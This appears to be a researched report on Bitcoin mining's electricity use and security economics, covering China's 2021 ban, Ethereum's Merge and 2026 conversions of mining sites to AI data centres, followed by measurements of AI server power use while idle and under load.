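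A miner may also switch off a profitable machine if somebody pays enough. *Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining* (2025) describes 1,000 machines that break even when electricity costs $104.20 per megawatt-hour. Their owner pays $88.50, so mining earns $15.70 per megawatt-hour, and the owner would make more by stopping if a grid operator offered more than that.

### Why electricity per transaction misleads

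Digiconomist's *Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index* has estimated that a single Bitcoin transaction uses 1,018 kWh, as much as an average American household uses in about 35 days. *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022) estimates about 660 kWh. These figures are averages over all transactions, so if the number of transactions doubled and nothing else changed, the figures would halve but miners would use the same amount of electricity.

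Miners get the same new coins whether a block contains 2,000 payments or none. Sedlmeir and colleagues write that the number of transactions has no effect on the electricity used for mining. *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* makes almost the same point and adds that measuring electricity use per transaction "frequently causes misunderstandings".

A payment does have some effect on electricity use, because its fee is revenue for a miner. At $56,000 per bitcoin, the fees in an average block come to about $1,180, or 59 cents for each of 2,000 payments. That buys about 12 kWh, so even if miners spent the whole fee on electricity, one payment would cause about 1% of Digiconomist's figure. The true effect is smaller still. Blocks were 98% full between July and October 2026, so when one person cancels a payment, another with a slightly lower fee usually takes its place.

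The per-transaction figure is useful for comparing the electricity Bitcoin uses with the number of payments it processes, and Sedlmeir and colleagues consider that electricity use disproportionate. But the figure doesn't show how much more electricity Bitcoin would use if someone made another payment.

A user who gives up Bitcoin can affect miners only through fees and the price of bitcoin. Someone who stops making payments but keeps their coins removes a few small fees. Someone who sells their coins also lowers the price slightly, which could matter more. Miners receive about 164,000 new coins a year, so a permanent one-cent drop in the price would lower the ceiling on their electricity use by about 33,000 kWh a year. An ordinary holder's sale probably has a smaller lasting effect than that, because other people can buy the coins.

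When many holders sell at once, though, the price can fall sharply. On 3 December 2026, bitcoin's price fell almost 14% after American security agencies urged upgrades to the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies and other services, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). If a fall like that lasts, it lowers the ceiling by the same percentage, even if the number of payments doesn't drop.

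### What miners' spending buys

What the money buys is protection against anyone rewriting the record, and the economist Eric Budish has analysed how much. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, starts from the same idea as the revenue ceiling, which is that competition leads miners to spend about as much as they earn:

number of machines × cost of running and owning each one for ten minutes = block reward

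The attack that worries Budish is a double spend. The attacker pays for something in bitcoin, waits for the seller to hand it over, and then publishes a longer version of the record in which the payment never took place. This requires more computing power than all the honest miners have, for as long as the attack lasts. It is unprofitable only if

block reward × cost of the attack, in blocks' worth of honest spending > value of the attack

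In Budish's main example, the attacker makes fraudulent payments for an hour, and sellers wait another hour before they release the goods. The attack is cheapest with about 59% of the total computing power. It then takes 14 blocks on average and costs as much as honest miners spend on 20 blocks. With bitcoin at $56,000, the new coins in a block are worth $175,000, so the attack would cost about $3.5 million.

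That isn't much protection for a currency whose users hold hundreds of billions of dollars. It is also expensive to improve, because protection grows only in proportion to spending, whereas a lock costs far less than the burglary it prevents. Budish quotes a 2016 blog post in which Buterin complained that "cost of attack and cost of defense are at a 1:1 ratio". To deter an attack worth $1 billion, miners would have to earn $50 million per block, or $2.6 trillion a year.

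Budish argues that no one has carried out such an attack because Bitcoin miners use specialised machines, called ASICs, which would lose their value if the attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin. Counting that loss makes the attack roughly 2,500 times as expensive, or nearly $9 billion in the example. According to the persistence argument, the machines' electricity use would vanish if mining were abandoned because they are useless for anything else. Their lack of other uses is also a large part of what protects Bitcoin from attack while they run.

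Budish doesn't find this very reassuring, because it works only if an attack would make the currency collapse. Someone who had bet on the price falling might want that collapse.

Bitcoin's protection against attack comes from the total cost of mining, and electricity is only part of that cost. If electricity became twice as expensive for everyone, miners would use less of it, but an attacker would also pay twice as much per kilowatt-hour. Lower electricity use therefore needn't make Bitcoin less secure if miners' total spending stays the same, but security does fall when miners use less electricity because the reward has fallen.

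### Would Bitcoin work the same with 99% of its miners gone?

People who think mining is wasteful sometimes say that Bitcoin would work exactly as it does now if 99% of the miners disappeared. *Elementary Bitcoin economics* (2022) makes the milder claim that miners could halve their hashrate without affecting the network's functionality, its users or miners' revenue.

If the miners left gradually, this would be right about payments, because the difficulty would fall along with the hashrate.

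If 99% of Bitcoin's mining power left overnight, payments would nearly stop because each block would take almost 17 hours instead of ten minutes. At that rate, the next difficulty adjustment could be nearly four years away, and it could cut the difficulty only to a quarter of its previous level. Returning to ten-minute blocks would take about five years unless miners came back or developers changed the rules.

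Miners would have good reason to switch their idle machines back on, because each remaining machine would earn more as the difficulty fell, up to 100 times as much as before if the price of bitcoin held. The network could stay at 1% of its former size only if something kept other miners out, such as a worldwide ban, or if the reward lost most of its value. Persuading miners to quit wouldn't save much electricity for long, because others would take their place.

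The usual objection to the 99% claim, and a strong one, is that someone could use the idle machines to attack the network. With 99% of machines idle, an attacker would need only slightly more than 1% of them to outguess everyone still mining. At the hashrate of late November 2026, that is about 38,500 S21 XP machines, drawing 140 megawatts. They would probably be cheap because they would have few other uses. An attacker who bought them cheaply would lose little if Bitcoin collapsed, so most of the extra protection that Budish attributes to specialised machines would be gone.

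The reply is weaker if owners scrap their machines instead of storing them, because the attacker would have to find or build new ones. And if miners left because bitcoin had become nearly worthless, there would be less to steal. But there is some evidence that small networks are at risk. Budish lists successful attacks on Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic, which are much smaller offshoots of Bitcoin and Ethereum. The attacks on Bitcoin Gold replaced as many as 22 blocks.

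Even short breaks in mining weaken the network. Kılıç and Akar study a future in which the subsidy is so small that miners switch off after each block and wait for enough fees to build up. In their baseline scenario, where miners can freely join and leave, the breaks begin in 2056 and average 2.4 minutes out of every ten by 2070. An attacker who kept mining through them would then need 43% of the total hashrate to overtake the honest miners, instead of just over half.

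Bitcoin could process the same payments with far less electricity, but with less protection against fraud. The protection needed depends on how much an attacker could gain, but the current protocol does not take that into account. Miners' spending instead follows the price of bitcoin and the halving schedule. *Targeted Nakamoto* (2024) proposes changing the protocol so that it balances security against carbon emissions.

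## What happened when mining stopped?

Miners have stopped on a large scale three times since 2021. China's government banned mining, Ethereum's developers removed the reward for it, and in 2026 a falling bitcoin price made many machines unprofitable while AI companies were offering high prices for mining sites. What happened to the electricity depended mostly on who else could use the machines or the power.

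### China's ban in 2021

China had nearly half of the world's Bitcoin mining in the spring of 2021. In May a committee of its State Council called for a crackdown, and over the next few weeks Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan and other regions ordered miners to shut down. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* estimates that global hashrate fell by 50%.

The drop appears slightly smaller when measured by Bitcoin's difficulty, which fell 45%, from 25.05 trillion in mid-May to 13.67 trillion in mid-July. That implies the hashrate fell from about 179 to 98 exahashes per second (EH/s, a quintillion guesses a second). The difficulty reflects an average over two weeks or more, so the hashrate was probably even lower on the worst days. Blocks took nearly 14 minutes on average in the second half of June, which slowed payments but didn't stop them. On 3 July the difficulty dropped by 27.9%, the largest single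 cut in Bitcoin's history.

Nobody metered the electricity this saved, so it has to be estimated. The Cambridge centre's revised figure for electricity use in 2021 is 89 TWh, and the hashrate averaged about 145 EH/s that year, so each EH/s needed around 70 MW. At that rate, losing 81 EH/s cut demand on the world's grids by roughly 5.7 GW.

The saving didn't last. In January 2022 the difficulty passed its old peak, eight months after the crackdown began and six months after the low. A Bitcoin ASIC can only mine, but its owner can ship it to another country. According to the Cambridge centre's map of mining, the United States' share of the world's hashrate rose from 17% in April 2021 to 35% in August, Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%, and Russia's from 7% to 11%. These shares rose partly because China's exit shrank the total, but the American hashrate itself also grew by about half in those four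 months. Kazakhstan then ran short of power, and its grid operator cut miners off in January 2022, so some machines had to move again.

The ban also stopped less mining than it appeared to. The same map showed China with no mining in July and August 2021, then 22% of the world's total in September. Miners can hardly have rebuilt that much in a month. The map relies on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so many of them had probably been mining in secret all along. If so, electricity use in China fell by less than the map suggested.

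The mining machines were moved to new sites fairly quickly, but at least some of the power suppliers they left behind found no replacement customers. Chinese media reported that owners of small hydropower stations in Sichuan were putting them up for sale after losing their main customers.

Changes in bitcoin's price complicate this account. The price fell from over $60,000 in April 2021 to about $30,000 in July, then reached a record of nearly $69,000 in November. Nearly all machines were still profitable after the fall, so it probably didn't switch many off, and the ban probably caused most of the drop in hashrate. But the later rise in price may have sped up the recovery. Miners had much more reason to find new sites at $69,000 than at $30,000, and their machines might have stayed in crates for much longer if the price had been lower.

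### Ethereum's change in 2022

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake, a change known as the Merge. No government was involved. The network stopped paying miners everywhere at once, so they could not keep mining Ethereum by moving abroad.

Researchers agree that the Merge cut Ethereum's electricity use by well over 99%. In *Cryptocurrencies on the Road to Sustainability* (2022), de Vries put the reduction at between 99.84% and 99.9996%. But researchers disagree about how much electricity Ethereum used before. De Vries's Digiconomist estimated about 78 TWh a year shortly before the change. *The Merge* (Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute, 2022), a report commissioned by the Ethereum software company ConsenSys, estimated that annual use fell from 22.9 TWh to 0.0026 TWh. Both starting points give nearly the same percentage reduction, but they differ by about 55 TWh a year,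 more than a third of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

Digiconomist assumes that miners spend a certain share of their revenue on electricity. The institute bases its lower figure on the hashrate and the hardware, and a quick check supports it. Just before the Merge, Ethereum's miners were making about 870 trillion guesses a second. Nvidia's RTX 3060 Ti, a popular graphics card at the time, could make about 60 million a second on roughly 130 watts when tuned for mining. Doing all the work would have taken 14.5 million of these cards, drawing 1.9 GW, or 16.5 TWh over a year. Real miners also had to power older cards, fans and the rest of the computer, so the institute's 22.9 TWh is plausible. To reach Digiconomist's 78 TWh, the same number of cards would have had to draw about 610 watts each, which is far too much. Revenue limits what miners can spend on electricity in the long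 run, but it's a poor guide to what they are actually spending, particularly when GPUs are scarce and expensive.

The Merge probably removed about 2.6 GW of demand overnight. It is also the best available test of one part of the persistence argument, because Ethereum miners mostly used GPUs, which have other uses. The test is whether the millions of GPUs that lost their main use at the same moment were then used for something else.

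Some miners switched to other currencies. The hashrate of Ethereum Classic, the largest of the alternatives, rose from roughly 60 trillion guesses a second to nearly 300 trillion around the day of the Merge, an increase equal to a little over a quarter of what Ethereum had lost. But Ethereum Classic was paying out only about $0.6 million a day in new coins, while Ethereum had paid around $20 million before the change. With five times as many machines sharing that payout, most couldn't cover their electricity costs, and about half of the peak hashrate was gone within a couple of months.

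Many owners sold their graphics cards second-hand, often to gamers. A card in a gaming computer might run for a few hours a day instead of 24, so it still uses electricity, but much less.

A smaller number of cards moved to AI. HIVE, a Canadian mining company, used some of its Nvidia cards for AI and other computing jobs. CoreWeave, which had started as an Ethereum miner, became one of the largest providers of AI computing, but mostly by buying new data-centre chips. A typical mining card had 8 gigabytes of memory or less, too little for a large language model. Other cards ended up in storage or as scrap. Nobody has a reliable count of how many went where.

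The GPUs had other uses, as the persistence argument would predict, but there wasn't enough demand for those uses to keep them all running. Whether a chip can do other work matters less than whether anyone will pay enough for that work to cover the electricity for millions of chips at once.

### The decline of 2026

Bitcoin's price reached a record of more than $120,000 in October 2025, and mining difficulty peaked a month later. Both then fell for months. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* describes the drop in difficulty as the third-deepest since miners adopted ASICs, after the drops that followed China's mining ban and the 2018 price slump. No single policy caused the latest drop, which the article attributes to the lower price, rising energy costs and the 2024 halving.

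| | Difficulty | Implied hashrate | Price of a bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2025 | 156 trillion | 1,117 EH/s | about $120,000 (October) |
| June–July 2026 | 125 trillion (June) | 894 EH/s | $63,100 (31 July) |
| Late November 2026 | 145 trillion | 1,039 EH/s | about $55,000 |
| December 2026 | 136 trillion (forecast) | 970 EH/s | $41,399 (5 December) |

By early November the difficulty was back at 148 trillion, within 5% of its peak, although articles from the summer describe one long retreat. It fell again only when the price dropped to about $55,000, as PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) reports, and then to nearly $41,000. Over the whole period the price fell by about two-thirds, while the difficulty fell by about 13%, even counting the forecast cut. The owners of efficient machines still had reason to run them, and the latest fall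 in price was too recent to have had its full effect.

Cambridge estimates that Bitcoin was drawing about 21.7 GW in December 2025. The June low in mining difficulty was 20% below the peak, which would have cut electricity use by roughly 4 GW if the average machine's efficiency had stayed the same. The true reduction was probably somewhat larger, because owners switch off their least efficient machines first. Much of the lost electricity use returned in the autumn.

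### Switched off or moved out?

A miner who switches off an unprofitable machine usually leaves it plugged in and waits for the price to recover. A machine removed to make room for AI loses its grid connection, and a higher bitcoin price won't bring it back to that site. Both kinds of shutdown lower the hashrate and therefore the difficulty, so a drop in difficulty doesn't show which kind caused it.

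Low revenue seems to have caused most of the fall in hashrate up to June. According to *Bitcoin mining capitulation*, CoinShares estimated in March that 15% to 20% of the world's mining machines were running at a loss, and about the same share of the hashrate had gone by June. The rebound also suggests that revenue was the cause. Mining revenue was about $32 a day per PH/s in late July and averaged nearly $36 between July and October, and mining difficulty climbed as revenue improved. Some of the machines added during the rebound may have been new, but miners were adding hashrate again during the rush to AI.

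The known conversions are also too small to explain the fall. About 220 EH/s disappeared between the peak and the June low. Core Scientific, one of the American companies that has moved furthest towards AI, had only 18.5 EH/s in autumn 2025, including machines it hosted for customers. It had not removed all of those machines by June, but even if it had, they would have made up only about 8% of the loss. Other companies were converting sites too, so the total share is higher, but AI would have had to displace about six fleets of that size to account for half of the loss.

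Individual companies, by contrast, can cut mining even when the bitcoin price is high. According to Blockspace's *Core Scientific releases Q3 2025 earnings, reports 45% boost to AI revenue*, Core Scientific cut its own mining from 20.4 to 16.3 EH/s over the year to autumn 2025 and used the power for GPUs. Bitcoin was approaching its record price at the time, so poor revenue can't have been the reason.

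The same was true in early 2026. Core Scientific's revenue from its own mining fell from $67.2 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $30.1 million a year later. According to The Block's *Core Scientific shares slip after bitcoin miner swings to Q1 net loss*, the average bitcoin price was 18% lower and the company mined 45% fewer coins, a drop it attributed mainly to its move into AI hosting. The lower price alone would have reduced mining revenue to about $55 million.

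By contrast, 24/7 Wall St.'s *MARA Holdings Q3 2026* (2026) reports that MARA, another large American miner, mined 24.4 bitcoins a day in the third quarter of 2026, up from 23.3 a year earlier, even though the average price of the coins it mined was 37% lower. A low price alone didn't make it mine less. MARA also wants to lease out data centres, but those leases may not come until 2027.

### Core Scientific's electricity bill

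Core Scientific plans to leave Bitcoin mining altogether by 31 December 2026, according to PRISM MarketView. Its new business is colocation, in which it provides the building, power and cooling, and a tenant installs its own computers. The main tenant so far is CoreWeave, the former Ethereum miner. According to BitcoinMiningStock's *Core Scientific, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, by spring 2026 Core Scientific had handed over a 65-megawatt site in Marble, North Carolina, and the 30-megawatt first phase of one in Dalton, Georgia, and it expected to deliver 590 megawatts by early 2027.

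The company's accounts make a before-and-after comparison possible, because they separate the cost of power for mining from the cost of power for tenants. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific (2026) reported the following, in millions of dollars:

| Cost of power | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining for itself | 30.7 | 27.3 | 17.9 |
| Mining for customers | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
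| Colocation tenants | 3.5 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Total | 37.4 | 51.6 | 55.3 |

The company's power bill for mining fell by 40% in a year, but its total power bill rose by 48%. Higher electricity prices could explain the whole increase only if the price per kilowatt-hour had also risen by at least 48%. It's much more likely that the sites used more electricity.

The comparison starts from a low point, because by spring 2025 Core Scientific had already shut down part of its mining but had few tenants. In the first nine months of 2025, its mining operations cost $92 million less than a year earlier, while its colocation costs rose by only about $15 million, according to Core Scientific's *Form 10-Q/A*. Those totals include staff and depreciation, so they are only a rough guide to electricity use, but they suggest that many months passed between the miners' removal and the tenants' arrival. A proper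 before-and-after comparison would start from 2024 and would probably show a smaller rise.

By the third quarter of 2026, Core Scientific's tenants were paying for 485 megawatts of capacity, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). They may use less than they rent. At full power all year, they would use about 4.2 TWh.

The accounts also show why the company wanted to leave mining. In the second quarter, its own mining brought in $21.5 million and used $17.9 million of electricity, so the machines were still worth running by the simplest version of the shutdown rule. Staff, upkeep and other running costs came to another $5.9 million, leaving a loss of about $2.3 million. Including depreciation, the wear on machines the company had already bought, the loss was $12.2 million.

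Mining was close to the point where it makes sense to stop, but the main attraction of leaving was the licence fees that AI tenants paid. For every dollar spent on electricity, mining left about 21 cents to cover everything else. Tenants paid for their own electricity, plus $2.82 in licence fees for every dollar of it. Mining revenue would have had to more than triple to leave as much. AI buildings are much more expensive, and licence fees have to pay for them over many years, so these figures don't compare profits. Still, they show how a company can have good reason to shut down mining machines that earn more than their electricity costs.

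### Hut 8's tenant and Soluna's power lines

Hut 8 is paying American Bitcoin, a Bitcoin mining company it controls, to leave and make room for AI. Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026), an AI-written digest of company filings, describes their agreement of 27 November 2026. American Bitcoin has 45 days to leave after receiving notice. The first notice covers about 200 megawatts of capacity and 14.9 EH/s of machines, for which American Bitcoin expects to receive about $243 million, mostly in monthly payments over three years.

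Low prices alone would not have retired these machines. Dividing 200 megawatts by 14.9 EH/s gives an efficiency of 13.4 J/TH, about the same as the S21 XP, which could still cover its electricity cost at 5 cents per kWh in early December. At December's record-low revenue, machines like these would have earned about $16 million a year more than their electricity cost, or $48 million over three years. At the average revenue of July to October, they would have earned about $320 million over the same period. The payment falls between the two, so it is generous if mining stays as bad as it was in December and low if the good months return. Since Hut 8 controls both sides of the deal, the price is weak evidence of what an independent miner would have accepted. The payment is this large because Hut 8 wants the power connection, and it has signed AI leases worth $35.4 billion.

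American Bitcoin is keeping its machines and plans to move them. If it finds enough power elsewhere, the network will lose 14.9 EH/s for a few weeks or months and then regain it, while an AI tenant takes over the 200 megawatts.

Soluna, a smaller company with sites in Texas, plans to move electricity from its mining buildings to new AI buildings. On 3 December it announced that it had bought the right to redirect power from two mining sites, Dorothy 2 and Kati 1, without needing its investment partner's consent. The planned AI buildings are part of the same projects and include one of about 75 megawatts at Dorothy and a first phase of about 166 megawatts at Kati. According to Basis Desk, the price was $10 million in cash and a stake of 8% to 9.5% in each of the new projects. Both mining sites were still running at the time of the announcement, and part of their earnings goes towards Soluna's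 debts. Mining may continue there until the AI buildings are ready.

### What a conversion keeps

AI companies want mining sites for their land and grid connections, including the substations and high-voltage lines, because these spare them the wait for a new connection. But existing mining sites can't supply everything these companies need. Core Scientific spent $232.5 million on land and development rights in the first half of 2026 and plans to expand its site in Pecos, Texas, from 300 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts.

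The buildings and the cooling are much less useful. Many mining sites are little more than sheds or containers with large fans, because a miner whose machines stop for an hour loses only that hour's income. AI tenants want liquid cooling, backup power and fast network connections. At Pecos, Core Scientific is putting up a new 431,000-square-foot building for 185 megawatts of computing, according to BitcoinMiningStock. Elsewhere it has been demolishing existing facilities. Its *Form 10-Q/A* corrects an accounting mistake in which the company kept on its books the value of assets it had already committed to demolish, overstating its property by about $124.7 million in September 2025.

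In the first quarter of 2026, Core Scientific wrote down its property and equipment by another $266.5 million. A write-down records that a company expects to get less from its assets than it had thought. A company can do this while the machines are still running, so the figure doesn't measure how much equipment was scrapped.

The sales figures give a better idea of the used equipment's value, which was very small compared with that of the sites it stood on. In the first half of 2026, Core Scientific received $3.9 million from selling property and equipment and recorded a $14.9 million loss on disposals. It also set aside $33.3 million of property for sale and took a $19.5 million loss when it revalued what it was selling. Over the same six months, it invested nearly $1.2 billion, mostly in the new business.

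Core Scientific paid $41.9 million to cancel a 2024 contract to buy mining hardware from Proto, a division of the payments company Block, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Pays $42M to Exit Block’s Bitcoin Mining Deal* (2026). The cancellation covers all future deliveries, but Block can still try to sell the hardware to others, so it doesn't necessarily mean that fewer machines will end up on the network.

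### Does a conversion save any electricity?

When an AI tenant replaces a miner, Bitcoin's electricity use falls and AI's rises. Whether the site uses more or less depends on how hard the new tenant runs its machines. A mining site with a 200-megawatt connection uses about 1.75 TWh a year if it runs constantly at full power. If AI servers on the same connection averaged 65% of their maximum, as de Vries-Gao assumes, the site would use about 1.14 TWh. Core Scientific's bills went up instead, but it was filling empty capacity and adding more.

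Converting a mining site to AI may reduce Bitcoin's total electricity use only temporarily. A conversion in Georgia or Texas doesn't change the price of bitcoin or the number of new coins, so other miners have good reason to fill the gap, as they did after China's ban. A conversion could therefore add most of the AI tenant's electricity use to the world's total while subtracting very little of the miner's.

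That wouldn't hold if AI companies took so many of the good sites that miners had to pay more for power. If every miner's price rose from 5 to 6 cents per kWh, the same revenue would buy a sixth less electricity. Mining difficulty recovered quickly in the autumn, which suggests this hasn't happened much so far, but most of the large conversions are still under construction.

Ethereum's case turned out differently because the reward for mining disappeared, so no one could take over from the miners who left. Smaller currencies didn't pay enough to keep their machines running. For electricity use, this is much closer to people giving up mining than anything that has happened to Bitcoin. China drove Bitcoin miners out of one country, and low prices drove out those with the highest costs, but in both cases the remaining miners still earned rewards.

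None of the three episodes had a control group, so we can't tell how much of each change would have happened anyway. Bitcoin's price moved a great deal during two of them, and the Merge came during a slump that had already made mining less profitable. The evidence on conversions also comes mostly from publicly traded American companies, which have an incentive to publicise large AI leases. Miners who abandon small sites don't usually announce it, so the share of old mining sites that find a new tenant is probably lower than news coverage suggests.

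Timing matters even more. When the hydropower stations in Sichuan lost their miners in 2021, no one was waiting to replace them, but in 2026 a mining company with a grid connection could choose between AI tenants. Demand for electricity continued at the sites in Texas and Georgia because AI companies wanted the power, so we can't infer from those sites who would want it if AI companies left.

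## How much electricity does an AI server use without requests?

An AI server that is on but idle draws roughly a quarter as much power as a busy one. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power use of a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. The server drew 1.86 kilowatts (kW) while idle and a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model. Software that stresses every chip at once raised its draw to 8.43 kW, well below the manufacturer's maximum of 10.2 kW, which is the figure de Vries used for Nvidia's servers.

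If this server were left on without work, its electricity use would therefore fall by about three-quarters. Servers left on but idle after AI is abandoned would use far less electricity than servers given other work.

### A straight line from idle to full

The simplest model of a server's power is

power = idle power + utilisation × (full power − idle power)

Utilisation is the share of the server's capacity in use, from 0 to 1. Idle power is the baseline, and the rest of the formula gives the marginal electricity. A server that draws 1.86 kW at idle and 8.43 kW at full load draws about 66 more watts for each extra percentage point of utilisation.

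*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives the average power of each of three training runs on the Brookhaven server. We can check the formula against these figures.

| Training run | GPU utilisation | Power predicted by the formula | Measured average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 512 images at a time | 36% | 4.2 kW | 4.6 kW |
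| Image classifier, 4,096 images at a time | 77% | 6.9 kW | 5.8 kW |
| Language model | 93% | 8.0 kW | 7.8 kW |

The formula is about 20% too high for the second run and closer for the others. That is accurate enough for a rough estimate, but utilisation measures only how busy the chips are, not how efficiently they work. Both image classifiers did the same training job. The run with small groups of images took nearly 27 hours and used 123 kWh, while the run with large groups drew more power but finished in just over five hours and used 30 kWh.

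Newkirk and colleagues use curves instead of a straight line. The simplest is

power = idle power + extra power at saturation × *x* ÷ (*α* + *x*)

where *x* is the amount of computation and *α* sets how quickly the curve flattens. Each additional unit of computation adds less power than the one before. The researchers suspected that an S-shaped curve might be closer to the physics, because chips can do a little work with circuits that are already on. But that curve has more unknowns to estimate, and they had only nine training runs.

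### Why batching breaks the line

The bigger problem with the straight line is that AI chips can answer many people at once. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory. Adolf (2026) explains in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* that when a chip handles requests together, which is called batching, it reads the weights once per step however many conversations share that step. If 32 conversations share a step, each accounts for 1/32 of the reading.

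An H100 with a model loaded but no requests draws about 122 watts, according to *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026). *The 1/W Law* (2026) fits a curve to measurements of an H100 serving between 1 and 256 requests at a time, over which power rises from about 300 watts to about 600. The first request therefore adds roughly 180 watts, and the next 255 together add about 300, or just over 1 watt each. These figures are rough because the measurements come from different experiments, but they show that how much electricity a request adds depends heavily on how many others the chip is already handling.

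Watts per request exaggerate the benefit of large batches, because each answer takes longer in a large batch. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured energy directly for 46 models on H100 and newer B200 GPUs, and found that larger batches can cut the energy per token to between a third and a fifth of what smaller batches use.

Memory limits how many requests a chip can handle at once. The chip has to store data for every conversation in progress, and longer conversations need more room. On a B200, Chung and colleagues could run up to 512 ordinary chats at a time with Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized model, but only 128 requests that required long reasoning. A chat response used 95 joules (0.026 Wh) and a reasoning response used 2,192 joules (0.61 Wh), or 23 times as much. The reasoning responses were 11 times as long, and each token used about twice as much energy.

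*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that a longer answer can use more energy per request but less per token, because it spreads the fixed energy over more tokens.

### Two kinds of idle

A GPU with nothing to do draws more power if an operator has loaded a model onto it. Vadari measured this on four types of GPU:

| GPU | No program loaded | Program loaded, no requests | Rated maximum |
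|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 54 W | 80 W | 300 W |
| L40S | 36 W | 103 W | 350 W |
| H100 | 72 W | 122 W | 700 W |
| B200 | 182 W | 234 W | 1,000 W |

The increase occurs because Nvidia's software raises the GPU's clock to full speed when a program connects and keeps it there in case work arrives. A setting that Nvidia introduced in late 2025 turns this off and eliminates nearly all the extra power use. With the setting on, the first request after a pause takes about 0.15 seconds longer on an H100, and later ones are as fast as before. The size of the model doesn't cause the increase, since power changed by less than 1 watt when Vadari filled the GPUs' memory step by step, by as much as 72 gigabytes.

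Measurements of GPUs alone leave out most of an idle server's consumption. Eight H100s with no model loaded would draw about 0.57 kW, but the idle Brookhaven server drew 1.86 kW. Most of the other 1.3 kW presumably went to its fans, CPUs, memory and network equipment.

*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) recorded 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. While programs were loaded, the GPUs spent about a fifth of their time waiting, which used 10.7% of their energy. Waiting used 48% of the energy for services that answered live requests, because people send requests at irregular intervals, but only 6% for training.

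A university's GPUs probably spend more time waiting than a large company's. To get closer to commercial conditions, Lei and colleagues replayed records of requests to OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba's Qwen on their own machines. The machines used between 7% and 65% of their energy while waiting, depending on the record. The higher figures may be overestimates, because the replays used L40S GPUs, which had the largest increase in Vadari's test, and kept the number of GPUs fixed when demand fell.

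Operators can reduce the baseline without turning away any users. One way is to unload a model during quiet periods and load it again when somebody needs it. This saves energy if the pause is longer than

break-even time = power while loading × loading time ÷ extra power while waiting

Vadari estimates that loading a model with 70 billion weights onto an H100 takes 45 seconds at 300 watts. Keeping the model loaded between requests draws an extra 50 watts, so unloading it saves energy only if the gap lasts longer than about four and a half minutes. An operator can also send all requests to a few GPUs and leave the others unused. When Lei and colleagues did this with eight GPUs, energy use fell by 44%, but the time within which 95% of requests finished rose by at least 80%. Companies that promise fast answers may prefer to pay for the idle power.

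### One request on a quiet server and on a busy one

Suppose a company uses a server like Brookhaven's for a chatbot. At idle it draws 1.86 kW, and loading a model onto all eight GPUs adds about 0.4 kW, for a baseline of 2.26 kW. At full load it draws 7.92 kW, as it did while training the language model. Suppose also that it can answer 20,000 requests an hour, a round number chosen for illustration. The straight-line model gives

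marginal electricity per request = (7,920 − 2,260) ÷ 20,000 = 0.28 Wh

average electricity per request = 2,260 ÷ requests per hour + 0.28 Wh

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Server power | Average per request | Marginal per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 2.54 kW | 2.54 Wh | 0.28 Wh |
| 5,000 | 25% | 3.68 kW | 0.74 Wh | 0.28 Wh |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5.09 kW | 0.51 Wh | 0.28 Wh |
| 18,000 | 90% | 7.35 kW | 0.41 Wh | 0.28 Wh |

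The average falls because more requests share the same 2.26 kW. Skipping a request saves about a ninth of the average on the quiet server and about two-thirds on the busy one. A different capacity would change all the figures per request in the same proportion, so these fractions would stay the same. Batching would change them, because the marginal electricity would also fall as the server filled up.

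A real service shows a similar gap. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) tracked the open language model for about 18 days as it ran on 16 A100 GPUs in Google's cloud. It handled 230,768 requests, one at a time, and used 914 kWh, an average of 4.0 Wh per request. Even when almost nobody was using it, it used about 0.28 kWh every ten minutes, and this baseline accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total. Dividing the rest by the number of requests gives a marginal figure of about 0.95 Wh each, roughly a quarter of the average.

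### Cooling and the rest of the building

Engineers usually describe a building's overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = electricity used by the whole data centre ÷ electricity used by its computing equipment

A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 10% to the computers' electricity use. Newkirk and colleagues write that this overhead rises in direct proportion to that use, other things being equal. That makes sense for cooling, because the building has to remove all the heat the chips produce. If all overheads rose this way, a PUE of 1.1 would raise the marginal electricity in the chatbot example from 0.28 to 0.31 Wh.

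Some equipment runs regardless of load, though. Luccioni and colleagues measured part of Jean Zay, the French supercomputer on which BLOOM was trained, in three states:

| State | Total power |
|---|---|
| Servers off; network, storage and cooling on | 27 kW |
| Servers on but idle | 91 kW |
| Servers training BLOOM | 200 kW |

The first 27 kW doesn't depend on the servers. It equals 42% of what the servers draw when idle but only 16% of what they draw when training, so this overhead too shrinks per unit of work as the servers get busier. The PUE formula defines overhead slightly differently, because it counts networks and storage as computing equipment.

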